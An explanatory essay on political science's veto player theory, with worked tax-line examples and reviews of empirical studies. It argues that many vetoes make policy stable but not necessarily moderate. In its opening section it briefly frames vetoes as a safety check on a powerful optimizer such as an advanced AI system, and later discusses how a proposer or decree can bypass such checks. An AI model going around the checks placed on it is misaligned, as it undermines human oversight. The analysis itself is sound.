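# Why veto-player policy stability is not the same as moderate outcomes

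## Veto players, the status quo and what policy stability means

Veto player theory is a political science theory about how hard it is to change policy. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. Broadly, policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their aims are further apart. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), extended it in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) and expanded it into a book, *Veto Players* (2002). He wanted a way to compare political systems that the usual labels classify poorly. For example, Italy is parliamentary and multiparty, while the United States is presidential with two parties, but in both countries a new law needs the agreement of several players.

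The underlying thought is much older, and in its older form it was already an argument about safety. James Madison, in a passage of the *Federalist* that Tsebelis quotes, argued that two legislative chambers are less likely to join in a "sinister" combination the more they differ from each other. A longer chain of reasoning starts from the same place:

1. Many players with differing aims must agree before policy changes.
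2. So policy moves little from wherever it stands.
3. So the outcomes are moderate.
4. So a powerful optimizer (an agent or organization that searches effectively for ways to achieve a goal, such as an advanced AI system) is tame while it works inside such a system.

Tsebelis argues that many vetoes keep policy changes small, but he does not try to show that small changes lead to moderate outcomes. That step also requires the premise that policy was moderate when the vetoes took hold. Madison's argument has a similar limit, because a second chamber that can block a sinister new law can also block the repeal of a sinister old one. The conclusion about the optimizer also assumes that the optimizer can act only by winning the veto players' agreement.

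### The vocabulary

The status quo is the policy that stays in force if the players reach no agreement. If the law carries last year's budget forward when parliament fails to pass a new one, last year's budget is the status quo. Tsebelis concedes that "default" would be more exact, because when players fail to agree, the result is sometimes different from the existing policy, though the two are usually the same. He cites Herbert Doering's study of 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, in which parliaments' final vote was between the bill and the status quo in 73 percent of cases.

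Who counts as a veto player depends on the constitution and on the parties. In Greece, only the parliament has to agree to change a law, but in the United States the House, the Senate and the president all have to agree, unless two thirds of both chambers override the president. Tsebelis calls these institutional veto players. He also counts the parties in a governing coalition as partisan veto players, because a government that depends on three parties cannot legislate against any one of them.

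Each player has an ideal point, the policy that the player likes best. For a legislator voting on the defence and social security budgets, this is the pair of sums she would choose if she decided alone. The simple models assume that she prefers whichever policy is nearer to that point and is indifferent between two budgets at the same distance from it. Real legislators may mind overspending more than underspending, but Tsebelis leaves this out to keep the geometry simple and argues that it would not affect the logic.

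The winset is the set of policies that all veto players prefer to the status quo. If two coalition partners both want a higher state pension, the winset contains every increase that both prefer to the present rate. When the winset is empty, nothing can replace the status quo, which then belongs to the core, the set of policies that, once in force, the veto players cannot agree to change. If one partner wants lower taxes and the other wants higher ones, every rate between their two ideal points is in the core, because a move in either direction makes one of them worse off. Constitutional rules can make the core very large. *Veto Players and Constitutional Change* (2018), an article on the constitution that Chile inherited from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, describes chapters that can be amended only by two thirds of the members of each chamber, so a little over a third of either chamber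 can block a change.

A veto player is absorbed, meaning he adds no further constraint, when his aims lie between those of other veto players. A centrist party that joins a coalition of left and right will accept any change that both of its partners accept. Tsebelis proves the general result geometrically, using the line halfway between the status quo and a proposal. Everyone who prefers the proposal has an ideal point on the proposal's side of the line, so anyone whose ideal point lies between theirs is also on that side and prefers the proposal too. In France, a president from the parliamentary majority makes no difference as a veto player, whereas François Mitterrand, facing a majority of the right, refused to sign its ordinances and forced it to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

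### Three predictions

Tsebelis wants to explain policy stability, which is the difficulty of moving policy far from the status quo, wherever the status quo lies. He gauges it by the size of the winset. A small winset leaves few alternatives, all close to the existing policy, and if changing a law takes much effort, the players may not adopt any of them.

Tsebelis predicts that adding veto players never makes policy easier to change. A new veto player can remove policies from the winset but cannot add any. He says only that the winset "does not increase", because it stays the same if the existing players absorb the new one, meaning they already block every change it would block. Counting veto players can therefore be badly misleading, since ten who want nearly the same thing may constrain policy less than two who disagree.

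Distance between veto players matters for a related reason. Suppose one coalition partner moves further from the other along a straight line. Its old position now lies between the two partners, so before the move it would have accepted any change that both accept now. But it may now reject some changes that both would have accepted before, so the winset shrinks or stays the same.

The prediction about internal cohesion concerns bodies that decide by majority vote, such as parties and chambers. A party whose members agree closely behaves almost like one person. A divided party contains several possible majorities, and a proposal needs to please only one of them. Tsebelis expresses this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the members into two halves. If the yolk has radius r and the status quo lies at distance d from its centre, every policy that a majority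 prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of that centre. For a single person, r is zero. Greater cohesion usually means a smaller r, which leaves less room for change and makes policy more stable. Tsebelis finds the opposite effect in bodies that need a qualified majority, such as two thirds, because like-minded members can assemble the required votes for a wider range of changes.

Having many veto players with widely differing aims is sufficient for policy stability, but not necessary. A lone decision-maker may change a policy, or may keep it because he likes it.

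The bound d + 2r gives some support to the original inference because it grows with d. The further the status quo is from what the veto players want, the more room they have to change it. If they all stand far from the existing policy and on the same side of it, Tsebelis expects large changes to be possible. Vetoes therefore preserve only policies that at least one veto player would rather keep than exchange for anything the others would accept.

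### Pace and direction

Tsebelis calls himself agnostic about whether policy stability is good. People want institutions that protect the status quo if they like it, and institutions that can change it if they don't. His examples of a bad status quo are the French ancien régime and apartheid-era South Africa, where a small minority controlled the government, and his example of a good one is a country with established civil rights. In 2000 he added that the point seems trivial, but that he had been surprised by "how often people ignore this tautology". Inferring moderate policy from the number of vetoes alone is one way of ignoring it.

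The Russell Sage Foundation's *George Tsebelis*, a summary of the project that became his book, describes his view that political institutions influence the pace of legislative change more than the direction of policy. In the book, Tsebelis compares institutions to shells and says their results depend on the actors who occupy them.

Tsebelis expected many veto players to keep budget deficits near their existing level, whereas a rival argument in economics predicts high deficits because each player demands a share of the spending. He reports two studies that support his view. Robert Franzese found that advanced industrial countries with many veto players kept their existing pattern, while countries with single-party governments could change theirs. Italy continued to combine high debt with high deficits, and Switzerland low debt with low deficits. Daniel Treisman studied 87 countries in the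 1970s and 1980s and found that federal countries locked in low inflation if they were advanced economies and high inflation if they were developing ones. These cross-country correlations cannot establish causation, but they count against the view that vetoes favour either prudent or profligate policy.

### Pivots and the gridlock interval

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applied similar reasoning to the United States Congress to explain why gridlock is so common, even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Krehbiel focused on pivots, the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill reaches a required majority, which is usually larger than a simple majority. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the book, the pivotal vote is the one that stops a filibuster (a minority's use of prolonged debate to hold up a bill in the Senate) or overrides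 a presidential veto.

In this example, the legislators stand in a row from left to right by their position on a single issue, with the president towards the right. In the order of play that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces from the book, the median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The filibuster pivot then decides whether the bill can go forward, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress may override a veto.

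An existing policy that lies between the filibuster pivot on the left and the veto pivot on the right cannot be moved in either direction. A bill that shifts it right makes the filibuster pivot and everyone to his left worse off, and together they have the votes to block it by prolonging debate. A bill that shifts it left draws a veto, which the veto pivot and everyone to her right have the votes to sustain. The stretch between the pivots is the gridlock interval, which is the core of a legislature on one dimension. An election can move the pivots so that some policies fall outside the interval, which is how Krehbiel accounts for the short burst of lawmaking at the start of many presidencies.

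A law that lies beyond all the pivots can change, so the model does exclude some extremes. Even then, the new law often stops near a pivot, short of the median. Krehbiel's earlier article, *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996), showed that executive and legislative institutions "inhibit but not prohibit" the convergence of policy on what the median legislator wants. The extra hurdles can therefore leave policy further from the legislature's middle than the median legislator would put it. Krehbiel also takes the status quo as given, so his model explains why a policy stays where it is but not how it got there.

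### Moderate by whose measure

Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists "moderate status quo policies" among the causes of gridlock. "Moderate" here means lying between the pivots. That usage is reasonable for a study of Congress, but it measures moderation relative to the middle of the veto holders. Moderation can also be measured relative to the middle of everyone the policy affects, with or without a veto. The safety argument needs this wider measure because the promised safety is for everyone who has to live with the result. For that argument, a moderate outcome is a policy near the middle of what the people affected by it want.

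The middle position among the veto players is sometimes close to the middle position among the public. Tsebelis argues that political competition draws successful politicians towards the median voter, though he cites John Huber and G. Bingham Powell, who found governments nearer to that voter in multiparty systems than in two-party ones. The gap can be enormous where most of the affected people have no vote. The members of a ruling minority may disagree, bargain patiently and compromise on a policy that most of the population still detests.

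A policy can also be both stable and extreme when the veto players represent the public fairly well. If a single veto player's ideal point lies close to the status quo, Tsebelis expects only incremental change, however far away the others are. That one player can keep a policy in place even if nearly everyone else wants to abandon it.

If the status quo is near the middle of public opinion and has veto players on either side, the outcome is stable and moderate. The same rules and players could also have protected a policy near the edge of the core. A moderate policy may also stop being moderate if public opinion or circumstances change while the law stays the same.

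Policy can also be moderate without being stable. A single-party government in Britain has no coalition partner to consult and can rewrite a law soon after taking office. If electoral competition keeps each government close to the median voter, policy may change at every election but stay near the middle. Policy is moderate in that case because governments answer to voters, and a ruler who did not could use the same freedom to adopt extreme policies.

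## Which policies veto players freeze, worked out on a line

The simple models give exact answers when every policy is a point on a single line. Suppose the line measures a country's taxes, from −10 (the lowest anyone advocates) to 10 (the highest), and the middle of the population is at 0. Two parties, with ideal points at −2 and 3, govern in coalition, and each can veto any change.

A party accepts any policy at least as close to its ideal point as the status quo is. If the status quo is q and the party's ideal point is v, the party accepts any policy no farther from v than the distance |q − v|. A policy at the edge of that range leaves the party indifferent, and in this example an indifferent party votes yes. The winset is the overlap of the two parties' ranges.

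### Two veto players

In Case 1, the status quo is 2. The party at −2 is 4 away from it and accepts anything from −6 to 2. The party at 3 is 1 away and accepts anything from 2 to 4. The two ranges overlap only at 2, so the coalition keeps the policy it has. The same would happen with any status quo from −2 to 3, the range that forms this coalition's core.

In Case 2, the status quo is 9, close to the highest taxes anyone wants. The party at −2 is 11 away and accepts everything on the line up to 9. The party at 3 is 6 away and accepts anything from −3 to 9. The coalition can therefore replace 9 with any policy from −3 to 9.

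That range includes 0, which is what the middle of the population wants, but it also includes 8. The outcome depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose a finance minister makes one offer, and the parties must either accept it or keep 9. A minister whose ideal point is 8 offers 8, and both parties accept because they slightly prefer it to 9. A minister at −6 would like to offer −6, but the party at 3 would refuse, so he offers −3. He might instead offer −2.9, so that the party at 3 prefers the offer to 9. Taxes then end up lower than either party would have set them alone.

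### Adding a third

In Case 3, a third party with a veto and an ideal point of 9 joins the coalition. The status quo is also 9, so this party rejects every alternative. Taxes stay at 9, an extreme policy that the other two parties would have abandoned on their own, since both prefer a large cut.

In Case 4, the third party's ideal point is 0, the same as the middle of the population. When the status quo is 9, this party accepts anything from −9 to 9, which includes every policy that the other two both accept. The other two therefore absorb the new party, meaning that the winset is still −3 to 9 and a minister at 8 still gets 8.

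| Veto players | Status quo | Policies all of them accept | Minister at 8 gets | Minister at −6 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 3 | 2 | only 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 and 3 | 9 | −3 to 9 | 8 | −3 |
| −2, 3 and 9 | 9 | only 9 | 9 | 9 |
| −2, 0 and 3 | 9 | −3 to 9 | 8 | −3 |

Case 4 shows that giving moderates a veto may not moderate policy. The party at 0 wants exactly what the middle citizen wants, but its veto brings taxes no closer to that. The right to make the proposal would help it far more. Starting from 9, it could propose 0, and both of its partners would accept.

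### The general pattern

On a line, only the outermost veto players determine the core. It runs from −2 to 3 for the original coalition and from −2 to 9 once the high-tax party joins. An extreme veto player therefore stabilizes every policy between its own position and those of the other veto players, including extreme ones.

The population's position does not affect the core. If the only veto players were at 6 and 9, the core would run from 6 to 9, and a policy of 0 would not survive because both players would prefer something higher. When all the veto players are on one side of public opinion, their vetoes can therefore protect extreme policies and leave a moderate one open to change.

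When the status quo lies outside the core, the nearest veto player limits how far it can move. Suppose the rightmost veto player is at R and the status quo q is further right. The winset then runs from 2R − q to q, so its far end is the reflection of q across R. With R = 3 and q = 9, the far end is 2 × 3 − 9 = −3. The party at −2 doesn't affect this limit because it would accept even larger cuts.

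A new veto player can only remove policies from the winset, so it can enlarge the core but never shrink it, as Wikisum's *Tsebelis* also notes. In the example, adding the party at 9 increases the core's length from 5 to 11, and every added policy is further from 0 than those already in the core on that side.

The core can also grow without anyone rewriting the constitution. In some procedures the European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members, including absent ones, to propose an amendment. Tsebelis calculates that if a third of the members are away, three quarters of those present must agree. If half are away, the vote must be unanimous, so each member present has a veto. French governments in the Fourth Republic produced a similar effect when they announced they would not count Communist votes in their favour. On a line, a higher threshold means the required majority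 must reach further towards both ends, which widens the range of policies that nobody can change.

Real legislatures are less rigid than the example. With two issues instead of one, three individual veto players cannot change any policy inside the triangle that connects their ideal points. But a chamber that votes by simple majority can form different majorities for different bills, so some small changes may still pass. Tsebelis applies this reasoning to the House, the Senate and the president to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller changes were possible afterwards. For such legislatures, it is safer to read "frozen" as "closed to large changes".

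### Why a worse status quo helps the proposer

The minister's offer in Case 2 follows a model of public spending that Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They pointed out that many decisions have only one proposer, whereas economists often assumed that competition between candidates would lead to the budget the median voter wants. For example, a school superintendent puts a budget to the voters, who can approve or reject it, and no rival offers them a cheaper one. If they reject it, the schools get an amount determined by law. In the model, the superintendent wants the largest budget that will pass.

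Suppose the median voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection would leave the schools with $8 million, she accepts as much as $12 million. If it would leave them with $4 million, she accepts as much as $16 million, and if it would leave them with nothing, she accepts $20 million. Her preferences are the same in all three cases, but the superintendent can ask for more when rejection would give her a worse result.

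Romer and Rosenthal proved this without assuming that voters dislike spending too much and spending too little equally. They compared two levels of fallback spending, both below the median voter's ideal and funded by the same taxes as the proposal. If a proposal is above both levels, any voter who prefers it to the higher fallback must also prefer it to the lower one, which is even further below what she wants. The proposal therefore wins at least as many votes when the fallback is lower, and the largest budget that can pass is at least as big. If the fallback is already at or above the median voter's ideal, no larger budget can win a majority and the superintendent has to accept the fallback.

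In their bridge example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get them to approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a replacement so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper version. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of new bridge whatever the condition of the old one, as long as a new bridge was worth building.

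In their 1978 article, Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model in Oregon, where school boards could spend up to a legal limit without asking the voters. The limit was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year, and was zero in many districts. They predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low limit would spend more than districts with a high one. If competition between proposals drove the outcome, the limit should make no difference. The article does not report a result, so it supports the model's logic more than its accuracy.

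Two of their conclusions conflict with the idea that more vetoes mean more restraint. They found that most voters could be better off giving up part of their veto and letting the school board levy some tax without their approval, because they would no longer face the threat of having no schools. They also doubted a plan, then before Congress, to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. If a majority would never let a programme lapse, a fallback of zero could allow the agency to demand a larger budget.

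The tax example follows the same rule. With vetoes at −2 and 3, a minister at −6 gets a policy of 2 if the status quo is 4, 0 if it is 6, −3 if it is 9 and −4 if it is 10. When the status quo is 6, the population gets what its middle member wants, but this is a coincidence of where the minister and the old policy stand. A minister at 8 gets 8 whether the status quo is 9 or 10, since that is the policy he wants.

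*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) describes the case of a single veto player. The default is 0, the proposer wants 1, and the veto player wants a lower amount, l. If l is below one half, the most the proposer can get is 2l, which is again the mirror image of the default around l. This assumes that the proposer knows l. If he is unsure, he has to allow for the risk of a refusal. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) identifies conditions in which the proposer's best strategy is to let the veto player choose anything between the default and his own ideal point, which gives her most of the benefit.

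More vetoes do weaken the proposer. Tsebelis argues that the proposer's power shrinks as policy stability grows, and that when no change is possible, it doesn't matter who proposes. In Case 3, taxes stay at 9 whether the minister is at 8 or −6.

Where change is possible, it matters which institution has the right to propose it. Tsebelis argues that the legislature usually has this right in presidential systems, because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. In parliamentary systems, the government usually has it. He traces the distinction between proposing and vetoing to Livy's history of Rome, in which the tribunes of the plebs had "only the right of protesting by their veto" while their opponents held executive power. Livy thought the plebs would never have an equal share in government on those terms.

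### What a proposer can do when nobody has a veto

Removing vetoes makes change easier. From 1987, the Single European Act let European ministers take many decisions by qualified majority that any one government could previously have blocked. Tsebelis credits this change with hundreds of new pieces of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years. But when a group has no vetoes, a skilful proposer may be able to lead it to almost any policy.

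*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a model in which one person makes every proposal over a fixed number of rounds. In each round she offers an alternative to the current default, and the voters choose between the two by majority. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. The voters anticipate what she will do later, and she cannot commit in advance to any future offer.

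They proved that, with enough rounds, she gets her favourite policy from any starting point if the problem is "manipulable", and that otherwise some starting points deny it to her. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except her favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority of voters prefer. Their opening example has four policies and can arise with only three voters:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
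|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, and there are three rounds. The proposer offers y, then x, then w, and a majority accepts each one. The final outcome is w, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

Working backwards from the last round explains why. In that round she offers the policy she likes best among those that a majority prefers to the default, so she replaces z with y, y with x, and x with w. With two rounds left, a default of z therefore leads to x, and a default of y leads to w. So when she offers y in the first round, the voters know that accepting it will lead to w and rejecting it will lead to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept. Both would rather keep z, but if z were still the default in the last round, she would offer y, and voters 2 and 3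 would accept it.

Giving any one of the three voters a veto would have prevented this. Each prefers z to w, so the one with the veto could have refused every offer until the deadline and kept z.

The result requires a single proposer throughout and a deadline that the voters learn of while enough rounds remain. If the bargaining can go on indefinitely, the proposer in the example can get only y when she starts from z, because the voters no longer trust that a policy will last if she wants to change it. The problem must also be manipulable, and Ali and colleagues identify two broad classes of problems that are.

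One class is majority votes on policies with at least three dimensions, such as a bill that sets taxes, defence spending and pensions together. If each player prefers policies nearer to her ideal point, almost every arrangement of ideal points is manipulable. This is true even when the voters nearly agree and the proposer is far from all of them. If policies vary continuously, and under a mild assumption about how indifferent voters behave, the proposer can get as close to her favourite policy as she likes given enough rounds.

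The other class is decisions where the proposer can shift money or similar benefits between people. Here she succeeds under any voting rule that gives no individual a veto, even one that requires a very large majority. If she does not yet have everything she wants, either there is waste she can share out or some voter has something she can take. She proposes to take part of it and give a little to everyone else, who then vote in favour. Three rounds are enough if the rule requires at most two thirds of the votes, and ten are enough if it requires nine tenths.

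The theorem does not hold on a single line. Suppose the population votes on taxes by majority, with the median voter at 0 and the proposer at 8. If the default is −3, she can get 3, which is equally far from the median voter. Further rounds do not help her, because a majority will reject any move from 3 towards 8. She therefore has a reason to add other issues to the tax bill until it has three dimensions, even if she is already satisfied with current policy on those issues.

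These results assume that the voters and the proposer know one another's preferences and reason correctly about every later round. Ali and colleagues cite Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler's finding that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy. That fits the model, although chairs could be influential for other reasons too.

### What vetoes prevent

A veto holder never has to accept a policy worse for her than the status quo. A proposer cannot take from her to please the other voters, because she can refuse. In the tax example, the party at 3 stops a minister from moving taxes from 9 to −10, and the party at −2 stops another minister from moving them from 2 to 8.

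This protection sometimes extends to people who have no veto. If there are veto players on both sides of the population's middle, at 0, they absorb a player at that point, so he would approve any change that they all approve. They therefore can't agree to move policy further from the middle. The protection disappears if all the veto players are on the same side. Players at 3 and 9 could agree to raise taxes from 2 to 4, which is worse for the citizen at 0.

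Even where the protection holds, it depends on where policy starts. With veto players at −2 and 3, a country that starts with taxes at 2 will never have them at 8, but one that starts at 9 may.

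## When vetoes do moderate, and what the studies measured

Vetoes moderate policy most when it starts near the middle and someone powerful wants to move it a long way. On the tax line, suppose the status quo is 0, the middle of the population, and the veto players are at −2 and 3. A finance minister whose ideal point is 9 would set taxes there if he could act alone. The party at 3 would accept an increase of up to 6, but the party at −2 would accept none, so taxes stay at 0. This doesn't require anyone to change the minister's mind or know in advance what he wants. The same two vetoes would also stop a minister at −9.

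### Swings and promises

Vetoes can also reduce policy swings between successive governments. Suppose governments at −8 and 8 alternate in office. If each can act alone, taxes jump between −8 and 8 whenever the government changes. Taxes average 0 over time, but the country never has the policy its middle citizen wants.

Now suppose the parties at −2 and 3 can veto tax laws whoever is in office, and everyone considers only the current vote. If taxes start at −8, the government at 8 can raise them to 4. Its successor can lower them to 2, where they stay because 2 lies in the core. The governments have the same preferences as before, but taxes stop swinging and settle close to the middle.

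Stability also makes promises credible. Suppose a government promises low taxes to a company considering building a factory. Once the factory is built, the company can't move it, so the government is tempted to raise the tax. A company that expects this won't build. If a party that wants low taxes can veto the increase, the company has a reason to trust the promise, and even the government may be better off for having given up some freedom. Tsebelis associates this argument mainly with economists, who want governments to commit to rules, while political scientists more often want them to respond to new conditions. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts 2023) lists related arguments for supermajority rules, including balanced budgets and the protection of minorities.

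The commitment argument is a good reason to want vetoes, but it applies to any promise, including a government's promise to let its friends keep a monopoly. The veto must also belong to someone who wants the promise kept, so a second party that is just as keen to tax the factory gives the company no assurance.

### What has to be true

The minister at 9 fails because policy starts at a moderate position. If taxes were already at 9, he would make no proposal, and the veto players at −2 and 3 would have nothing to block. In the example with alternating governments, policy moved away from −8 only because a new government wanted to move it and neither veto player was close to −8. If the first government had stayed in office, taxes would have stayed at −8.

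Moderation also requires veto players on both sides of the middle, because players all on one side can agree to move policy away from the middle. Veto players at 3 and 5 would let the minister at 9 raise taxes from 0 to 6, but a single veto player at −2 would keep them at 0.

Finally, the minister must have no way to act without the veto players. If he can raise taxes by decree, their positions don't matter. Vetoes may even encourage others to go around them. Tsebelis expects that when a political system cannot produce change, judges or bureaucrats may legislate instead, or the government or regime may be replaced.

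### Better than what?

Whether vetoes moderate policy also depends on what would replace them. In the table below, a ruler at 9 either acts alone or needs parties at −2 and 3 to agree. The last column shows majority rule when anyone can make a proposal and the median voter is at 0.

| Status quo | Ruler at 9, acting alone | Ruler at 9, with vetoes at −2 and 3 | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
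| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| −6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The vetoes do at least as well as this ruler acting alone in all four rows, and far better in three. Compared with majority rule, they do worse in three rows and equally well in the fourth. Someone who fears a dictator and someone who wants to abolish a supermajority requirement can therefore both be right about the same institution.

The result depends on which tax level the ruler prefers. A ruler who prefers 1 would set taxes at 1 from any starting point if he could act alone, but with the vetoes he could not move them from 2. The table also makes majority rule look better than it sometimes is, because it assumes a single issue and open proposals. A lone proposer has much more control over the outcome when a majority votes on several issues at once.

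### When someone has to write the policy

These examples assume that every policy on the line is ready to adopt, but real policies take work to develop. A health care law needs rules that fit together, cost estimates and a plan for running it, and a badly written law may please nobody. Hirsch and Shotts built a model in which developing good policies takes effort, and found that vetoes can then help a centrist in ways that are impossible in the simpler models.

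In the model, a policy has a position on a left-right line and a quality, meaning things everyone values, such as cost savings or efficient administration. Each player's benefit from a policy is its quality minus the squared distance between its position and the player's ideal point. Two developers, one on the left and one on the right, decide at the same time whether to write a new policy and how much quality to give it. A centrist at 0 then chooses a policy to put forward. If either of two veto players rejects it, the status quo remains.

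The developers work on quality before a policy is chosen, and they can't recover that effort if theirs loses. Quality is specific to each policy, so the centrist cannot take a well-written proposal from the right and move it to 0 with its quality intact. But he can propose a zero-quality policy at any position. Hirsch and Shotts assume that the status quo has zero quality and lies between the veto players, and that the developers are at least as extreme as the veto players on their own side.

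Suppose two developers are at −6 and 6, and each gives up 3 units of benefit for every unit of quality they add. With no veto players, the centrist could adopt a zero-quality policy at 0, which gives him a benefit of 0. The developers compete to offer him something better, and his average benefit is about 4.9 under Hirsch and Shotts's formula.

When the veto players are moderate, at −1 and 1, and the status quo is at 0, both developers sometimes write policies, but they compete less hard. The vetoes limit how far either can move policy, so each has less to gain by winning and less to lose if the other wins. Hirsch and Shotts proved that when the status quo is at the centre, the centrist is always worse off with veto players than without them, so here he gets less than 4.9.

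Suppose the veto players are somewhat extreme, at −3 and 3, and the status quo is at −2. The right-hand developer dislikes the status quo intensely and will work hard to change it. But the veto player at −3 is close to the status quo and will accept a move to the right only if the new policy is of much higher quality. The developer's best choice is a policy at 0 with a quality of 8, which leaves the veto player at −3 exactly as well off as before because the extra quality makes up for the extra distance. The centrist gets the full 8, compared with 4.9 on average without vetoes.

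The left-hand developer writes nothing, because to win she would have to match a policy that already has a quality of 8, and the effort would outweigh anything she could gain. The veto player has already forced the other side to write a better policy than competition usually would, so the absence of a competing proposal doesn't mean that the process has failed.

If the veto players are highly extreme, at −6 and 6, and the status quo is still −2, the veto player at −6 demands so much quality for even a small move to the right that the right-hand developer gives up. The veto player at 6 likewise deters the left-hand developer from trying to move policy left. Policy stays at −2 with no quality, and the centrist's benefit is −4.

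When only one developer is at work, the new policy is a weighted average of her ideal point and that of the veto player on the opposite side. At a cost of 3, her ideal point has a weight of one third and the veto player's has two thirds. With a developer at 6 and a veto player at −3, the new policy is at 0. With the veto player at −6, it is at −2, which is why she had no reason to move a status quo already at −2.

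Under the same rule, the centrist can gain even when the new policy isn't centrist. If the status quo had been −5, the developer facing a veto player at −6 would have moved it to −2 and given the new policy a quality of 15. The centrist's benefit would be 11, more than in any of the earlier cases. This gain depends on the cost of quality. Hirsch and Shotts found that when quality costs more than about 3.7 per unit, veto players as extreme as the developers always leave the centrist worse off than having no veto players.

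These gains all come from policy change rather than stability. The centrist benefits when an off-centre policy is replaced and a developer has to make the replacement good enough to pass. When vetoes keep policy from changing in this model, he is always worse off than he would be without them. The gains also require something that both sides value and a developer who has to provide it to win consent. She would have nothing to offer if the two sides disagreed about what counts as a well-made policy.

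Hirsch and Shotts use the model to explain why centrist senators have kept the filibuster, which simpler models suggest they should abolish. They note that the Senate's pivots have moved apart since the 1970s, faster than the party medians have. Over the same period, the Senate went from both parties writing bills to the majority writing them while the minority obstructed, and later to widespread gridlock. The model predicts this sequence, but other explanations of polarization could fit it too. The central claim, that vetoes sometimes raise quality, remains largely untested because quality is hard to measure.

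### Counting new laws

Most tests of veto player theory measure how much law governments produce. In his 1999 study of labour legislation in Western Europe, Tsebelis counted the significant laws on working time and working conditions that governments passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose member parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer of them. That supports his prediction about policy stability, but the count cannot show whether labour law was moderate, because laws that shorten the working week and laws that lengthen it count equally.

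Krehbiel's theory implies that Congress should pass fewer laws when the gridlock interval is wider, but for years researchers found little support for this. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, thought this was because earlier researchers had counted laws that the theory doesn't cover. The theory concerns disputes between left and right, but lists of important laws also include laws on matters such as disaster relief and the reorganization of government departments. Gray and Jenkins therefore divided the political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark US laws since the Second World War into those that raise ideological disputes and those that don't.

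When the gridlock interval was wider, Congress passed fewer ideological landmark laws, as Krehbiel's theory predicts, and more non-ideological ones. Legislators who cannot agree on taxes may turn to subjects on which they can agree, though a correlation cannot establish that. The outcome variable is again the number of laws. If Congress passed no ideological laws, the count would be zero whether it was preserving a sensible compromise or an extreme policy from decades earlier.

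Even using a count to measure change requires an assumption about the policies that Congress inherits. Woon and Cook (2015), in *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies*, pointed out that earlier tests assumed these policies were evenly spread along the line and stayed that way. But the theory implies that if one Congress changes every policy outside the gridlock interval, the next has little left to change, even if its own interval is just as narrow. When Woon and Cook allowed for this history, they found that both the pivots and the parties affect how much Congress passes, though the parties' power over the agenda seemed to matter only for the most prominent legislation.

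### Finding the status quo

To learn whether vetoes protect moderate or extreme policies, researchers need to know where those policies lie. In *Reforming the equilibrium*, König and Finke (2007) used 82 expert interviews to compare governments' positions with the existing Nice treaty. Their sample covered 65 issues and 25 governments, each with a veto, in the negotiations over a European constitution. As the outcome, they measured whether the draft constitution changed the treaty on each issue.

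The draft changed about as many provisions as it kept. Read strictly, the theory predicts no change wherever even one government prefers the old rule, but governments could accept losses on some issues in return for gains on others. König and Finke found that change was more likely where governments stood to gain more from it. Governments that preferred the old rule also tended not to use their vetoes when their own parliaments or voters wanted reform. French and Dutch voters then rejected the whole text. The study measures the status quo, but its outcome is still only whether a provision changed, so it does not show whether the new provisions were closer to what Europeans wanted.

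Locating the status quo in Congress is harder because votes reveal only the midpoint between a bill and the status quo. If legislators to the left of 3 vote for a bill and those to the right vote against it, the midpoint is 3, but the bill could be at 1 and the status quo at 5, or the bill at −2 and the status quo at 8. Peress (2013), in *Estimating proposal and status quo locations using voting and cosponsorship data*, separated these cases by using data on which legislators signed on to a bill as cosponsors. Legislators tend to cosponsor bills close to their own views, wherever the status quo is. If cosponsorship indicates that the bill is at 1 and the vote divides at 3, the status quo must be at 5.

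Richman (2011), in *Parties, Pivots, and Policy*, instead used surveys in which candidates stated what policy changes they wanted. If a legislator thinks current policy is too conservative, the policy must lie to her right, and combining many legislators' answers narrows down its position. He found that parties and pivots jointly contribute to gridlock and shape how policy changes. This method comes closer to the question than counting laws because it estimates where policy lies, but the estimates cover only 15 broad issue areas.

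In *Proposal-Making Strategy and Status Quo Selection in Congress*, Crosson, Lorenz and Furnas (2025) produced a much larger set of estimates by adding the public positions that interest groups take on bills. Groups often take a position when a bill is introduced, so the method also works for bills that die in committee without a vote. The sample has 1,007 bills from the five Congresses between 2007 and 2016, and the main outcome is how far each bill advanced.

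Moderate bills got further than partisan ones. The most effective lawmakers also wrote bills closer to the median legislator's position, even when this took them away from their own preferences. An earlier draft, *Pivots or Partisans* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2023), also reports that members of the majority party, and especially committee chairs, moderate their proposals even though they have more power over the agenda.

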